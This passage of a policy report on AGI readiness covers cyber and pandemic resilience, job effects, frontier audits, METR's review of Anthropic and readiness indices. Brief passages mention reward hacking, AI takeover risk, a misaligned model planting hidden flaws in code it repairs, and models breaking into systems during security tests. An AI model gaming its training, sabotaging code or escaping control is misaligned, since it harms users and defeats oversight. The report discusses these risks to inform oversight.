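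This is the best example so far of a no-regrets measure proving useful. Governments developed the new standards because of quantum computers, and the standards turned out to help against discoveries made with AI too. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world was already changing its codes. Green's optimism depended on AI not breaking the new codes as well. That same week, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system relied on.

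The disclosure also depended on the goodwill of two companies, which chose to test for this ability, report what they found and keep the details secret. They acknowledged that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), but the secrecy prevents most organizations from judging their exposure. They have to change their encryption without being able to check the threat themselves, and a hospital with old equipment may take much longer to make the change than an AI company.

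### Defending against cyberattacks and pandemics

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats societal resilience as a backstop for incidents that model safeguards fail to prevent. It discusses measures such as stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-made content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. Brundage gave this kind of preparation an F in 2023.

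The clearest evidence of progress since then is in cybersecurity. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). By then, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

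Attackers soon caught up. In late September, officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, but two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and ordinary precautions would have stopped many of the attacks. But patches protect only the organizations that install them, and AI gives slow organizations less time to do so.

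IFP proposes a three-year program, Operation Patchlight, that would give defenders of critical infrastructure free computing power and AI tools to find and fix flaws in open-source code. Before 2030, a second project would use AI to translate old code into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of error. These plans look slow given IFP's own estimates. It expects Chinese organizations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, and it estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, they would double about seven times during Operation Patchlight. The program would still be useful, but defenders would have to work on the most important systems first.

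Pandemics are harder to defend against. IFP argues that AI can provide the knowledge that attackers mostly lack, but not the factories, equipment and supplies that defenders mostly lack. Its plan would require companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. The government would spend $80 million a year on sequencing samples from travelers, wastewater and clinics to find unfamiliar pathogens. It would also stockpile respirators, keep spare factories ready to make vaccines and drugs, and promise in advance to buy antivirals that work against many viruses.

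It is uncertain how much AI increases the threat of biological weapons. IFP notes that, as of mid-2025, studies had found no significant effect of AI on whether novices could make them. Models have improved since, and Anthropic now believes its best ones could meaningfully help someone who has basic training to do so. Respirators and early-warning systems would be worth buying even if AI adds little to the risk, since natural pandemics will continue.

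### Information and jobs

Trustworthy information gets much less attention in these proposals. One speaker at the Capitol meeting called advanced AI systems "deception machines" that could leave governments in a permanent fog of war, according to the Federation of American Scientists. None of its six options deals directly with fake media, and neither do IFP's 23 measures. Cameras and publishers could attach digital signatures to genuine material, as an alternative to countering each new kind of fake. Those signatures are a form of cryptography, so they will also need to move to the new standards.

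The proposals also omit support for displaced workers. Whether this is a serious gap depends partly on how soon AI will take jobs, and the studies published in 2026 disagree:

| Country | Finding on young workers | Wider finding |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers | No widespread displacement |
| France | Permanent hiring fell more in exposed occupations since late 2022 | No discernible fall in total headcount |
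| Canada | Hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring |

The American figures come from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. The French findings come from the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). The Canadian results come from Statistics Canada, as reported in Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

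The Canadian results are a reason not to blame AI for the whole decline. If young people also struggle to find jobs that AI barely affects, a weak economy may explain much of the problem. The American and French results are stronger evidence that AI has an effect, because both compare jobs more exposed to AI with jobs less exposed to it.

None of the three studies justifies emergency payments for mass unemployment yet, but they do suggest that governments should prepare for graduates being unable to find a first job. Governments usually plan for people losing jobs, and unemployment insurance generally does little for those who were never hired. Subsidized first jobs or training places might help them more. Governments could design and test such programs now and expand them if the gap widens. Waiting for total employment to fall would be risky, since a new benefit can take years to legislate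 and the models are improving much faster than that.

### Resilience, alignment or delay

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative but think that people and organizations will determine how quickly it has effects, because a new ability changes little until institutions adapt to it. On this view, society has some time and should use it to reform those institutions. Resilience also helps regardless of who built a model. A well-protected hospital, for example, is safer from every model, including one built by a careless or foreign company.

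People who want to slow development reply that slow adoption protects society least in AI research. A frontier company can immediately use a new model to develop its successor, without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. According to IFP, OpenAI and Anthropic leaders have predicted full automation of AI research by 2028. If this automation produced weekly jumps in capability, defenders could not keep up.

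Resilience also depends on alignment, which better public health and job programs would not improve. Operation Patchlight and the Rust project would both use AI to repair critical software, and a misaligned model could leave hidden flaws in it. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, who pioneered methods of training AI from human feedback, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people.

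Supporters of resilience can answer that even a misaligned model needs a way into the systems it attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Better security would have stopped some of them. Zero Energy weakens this answer, because its builders had followed many best practices and both Astra models still got in. However, it had no active defenders, so it did not test everything a resilient organization would do.

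The two camps also disagree about how fast AI research is accelerating. IFP reports that in August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup in general capabilities. In November, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate strengthens the case for urgency, but it covers only well-specified tasks, the kind AI already does best. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

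Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly released models trail the best American ones by about eight months, so the United States could lose its lead if it alone paused for long.

IFP suggests a compromise in which governments set danger thresholds for automated AI research in advance. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and researchers to safety work, resilience or useful applications. Greater resilience would allow a higher threshold, and slower research would leave more time to build resilience. An international version would require countries to check how rivals use their chips. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology for this, and until it is ready,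 enforcing an agreement would probably mean large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers.

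## Can readiness be verified or measured?

Outsiders can check some parts of AGI readiness, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the whole. Any score depends on evidence, and most of the evidence about frontier companies comes from the companies themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that these companies are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report.

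### Auditing whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) sets out how frontier AI audits should work. Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

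Most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company instead, including its software, computing hardware and decision-making, and how each affects the others. They want this because an accurate test of one model can still give a false picture. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request from the public while its weights are stored on a poorly secured server. A model can also do harm without being released, so auditors would need to know how employees use it and who can order them to stop.

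The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it adds | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | An outside check, mainly of particular systems, that relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
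| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, and coverage of the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A high AAL does not mean that a company is safe. An AAL-2 audit could find good evidence that a company's security is terrible.

According to Brundage and colleagues, neither the technology nor the organizations needed for AAL-3 and AAL-4 exist yet. AAL-4 is difficult because a dishonest company could leave a training run out of its records, so an auditor would need an independent way to find out what the company's chips had been doing. The auditor would also have to see valuable secrets without leaking them. To protect those secrets, a few auditors could read sensitive material on site, or an AI system could summarize material that the company cannot share. Brundage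 and colleagues propose research on such methods, followed by trials at the leading companies.

Even a good audit goes out of date, sometimes within days, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. Auditors would therefore state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. They would periodically reexamine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and use automated monitoring for systems that change quickly.

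Independence is also a problem, since an auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. The proposal would make auditors disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs. It would also create an "auditor of auditors", like the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

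### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of an outside check with unusually deep access. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks. The team interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

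METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled relies mainly on an index of test scores. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that the earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

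METR concluded that the true figure was probably around 2 but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, which falls well within that range. Even with exceptional access, METR could not determine whether the rate had doubled.

The cause of the speedup is harder to establish. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it and was confident that faster growth in the computing power ("compute") used to train models did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that researchers also need compute for experiments. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more chips to test their extra ideas. Counting those chips separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

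Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research computing power to the power of 0.45. Suppose that AI doubles the effective amount of labor but the number of chips stays the same:

2^0.55 × 1^0.45 ≈ 1.46

If the company doubles its research chips as well, progress doubles:

2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2

The extra chips matter a good deal in this example, but the company might not have bought them without AI's help, so whether to credit AI with their effect is partly a question of definition. The distinction matters for policy because Tadepalli's explanation strengthens the case for limiting research computing power.

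Readers cannot resolve the dispute because they cannot see most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the world less ready.

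METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it disputed parts of the company's account. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR (2026) had reviewed a previous risk report in May and concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its case, partly because it relied on a weak survey about how people used its model.

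These criticisms are evidence of METR's independence, though the arrangement has weaknesses. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions. One member of its team had also discussed a role at Anthropic and received an offer. That person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

In late November, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic refused on December 4 in a reply from White (2026), who broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar compromise, in which the public gets a redacted report while company boards and, in some cases, regulators get the full one.

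### What company scorecards measure

Scorecards cover more companies than METR could visit, but they rely on weaker evidence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government. It divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%.

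Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on protecting model weights by checking whether each had published evidence of three things: cybersecurity for its weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees had access. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study did not test anyone's security, so these scores don't show that most companies left their models almost unguarded. A company with excellent defenses could score zero by keeping them secret, and might have good reasons to do so. Some of the companies also did little model development, so they had fewer weights to protect.

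The score is still useful as a measure of accountability. The companies made public promises, and 11 published no evidence of whether they had kept this promise. However, only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish such information. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as proof.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They considered public material and companies' answers to a survey, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged their grades:

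| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

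Existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of far more capable AI, is probably the area most relevant to AGI readiness. No company scored above a D+ in it. All nine scored higher on information sharing, which had 10 indicators, while existential safety had four. A company could therefore raise its overall grade by publishing more about itself, without improving its ability to control far more capable AI.

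The index mostly measures how responsible a company's visible conduct looks to a particular group of experts. This is useful, and experts can notice when a policy that would pass a yes-or-no test has little substance. But the panel included prominent campaigners for stronger AI safety rules, and readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute also says that the ratings of the Chinese companies without published safety frameworks largely reflect China's regulations, so the index partly measures where a company operates.

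### What national indices measure

Governments also have readiness scores. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index* (2024) covers 174 economies and combines digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labor policies, innovation, and regulation. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index* (2024) ranks 188 governments by their own capacity, their technology sector, and their data and infrastructure.

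Both indices mainly measure how well a country could adopt AI and benefit from it. Fast internet and a skilled workforce would help with this, and might also help people who lost their jobs to AI find new ones. But they are little evidence of whether officials could respond to a stolen model or an engineered virus. A country might even score higher for connecting more hospitals and power stations to computer networks, which would give an AI-assisted attacker more targets. "Readiness" in these indices means being ready to use AI, whereas Brundage also meant being ready to govern it.

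### The choice between an average and the weakest link

Even with perfect evidence, someone would have to decide how to combine the parts. Brundage's 2023 grades for humanity's progress on AI governance make a simple illustration. Brundage did not combine them into one score, but on the usual American four-point scale, they would be:

| Ingredient | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding | B- | 2.7 |
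| Technical tooling | C- | 1.7 |
| Regulatory infrastructure | C+ | 2.3 |
| Legitimate decision-making | D+ | 1.3 |
| Societal resilience | F | 0 |
| Differential technological development | D+ | 1.3 |

The average is 1.55:

(2.7 + 1.7 + 2.3 + 1.3 + 0 + 1.3) ÷ 6 = 1.55

This falls between a D+ (1.3) and a C- (1.7). Under a weakest-link rule, which gives the whole the grade of its worst part, the result is an F.

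The rule also affects what looks like progress. Raising shared understanding from a B- to an A, worth 4.0 points, would lift the average to about 1.77. Raising societal resilience from an F to a D+ would have the same effect on the average, since either change adds 1.3 points to the total. But under the weakest-link rule, only the second change would raise the overall grade, to a D+.

An average makes sense when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, good public understanding might lead to better regulation, but it would not stop a spy from copying a model's weights. For dangers like this, the weakest area matters more. However, scoring only by the weakest area hides almost all progress, and it gives an unfair economic transition as much weight as a deadly pandemic. Applied to the Future of Life Institute's six areas, this rule would give Anthropic and OpenAI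 a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Meta and Mistral would get the same grade, although Meta's overall score is four times as high.

The choice of rule depends on which failures people are willing to accept, so no calculation can settle it. Publishing the separate grades at least lets readers apply their own rule.

### How pandemic scores fared against COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic tested one set of public health preparedness scores soon after they were published. The *Global Health Security Index*, released in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100. The United States ranked first with 83.5, but went on to report more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. However, the *Index* had stated that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only 40.2.

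In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared infection rates and the share of infected people who died across 177 countries, adjusting for differences such as the age of the population. They found no meaningful link between either outcome and countries' scores on the *Global Health Security Index* or other preparedness indices. Trust was a better predictor of infection rates, which were lower in countries where people trusted their government and one another. If trust caused the difference, raising trust between people to Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 40% of infections.

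Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, reached a more favorable conclusion in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They used excess deaths, or deaths above the normally expected number, because many poorer countries had failed to record COVID-19 deaths. After they also adjusted for age, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. The index may therefore have measured something useful, but it took years of data and argument to find that out.

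In AI too, having a capability differs from using it well. A country with good laboratories can still ignore their advice, just as a company with a good safety framework can rewrite it under pressure. An AI index that counted only plans, laws and staff would probably not capture this difference either. Trust might also matter in an AI emergency, if officials had to ask people to stop using a popular product or to believe a warning about fake videos.

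The comparison with COVID-19 has limits. The same virus reached almost every country, which gave researchers many outcomes to compare, but there are only a few frontier AI companies. One company's failure could also harm people in every country, however well their governments had prepared. There has been no AGI disaster to check readiness scores against. The COVID-19 studies are a reason to distrust an untested index, but they do not prove that every AI index would fail.

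### A moving target

A measure of AGI readiness has to compare today's preparations with systems that do not exist yet, so it depends on forecasts of AI progress, which have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and the public did badly. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic about the pace.

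Todd's own forecast illustrates the size of the errors. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. If a government had used such a forecast to schedule its defenses, they could have been ready too late even if it had met every deadline.

Scores given to companies also go out of date. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer index on June 3, 2026, three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. To interpret any readiness score, readers need to know which models and threats it is based on.

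Narrow parts of readiness can be tested clearly even if the whole cannot. A company can hire attackers to try to steal a dummy set of model weights and record whether they succeed. A hospital can disconnect its main computers for a day and time how long it takes to restore them from backups. Officials can hold a weekend drill in which a company reports a dangerous model, and measure how long they take to reach someone with the authority to act.

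Such tests measure performance, which the pandemic indices arguably missed, and they leave less room for arguments about weights and averages. It is also easier to see when they are out of date, as when both Astra models broke into the British government's hardest simulated network. A drill tests only the emergency its designers imagined, so passing it gives limited reassurance. Failing it is more informative because it identifies a specific weakness, which people can fix before the next drill without first agreeing on what AGI is.
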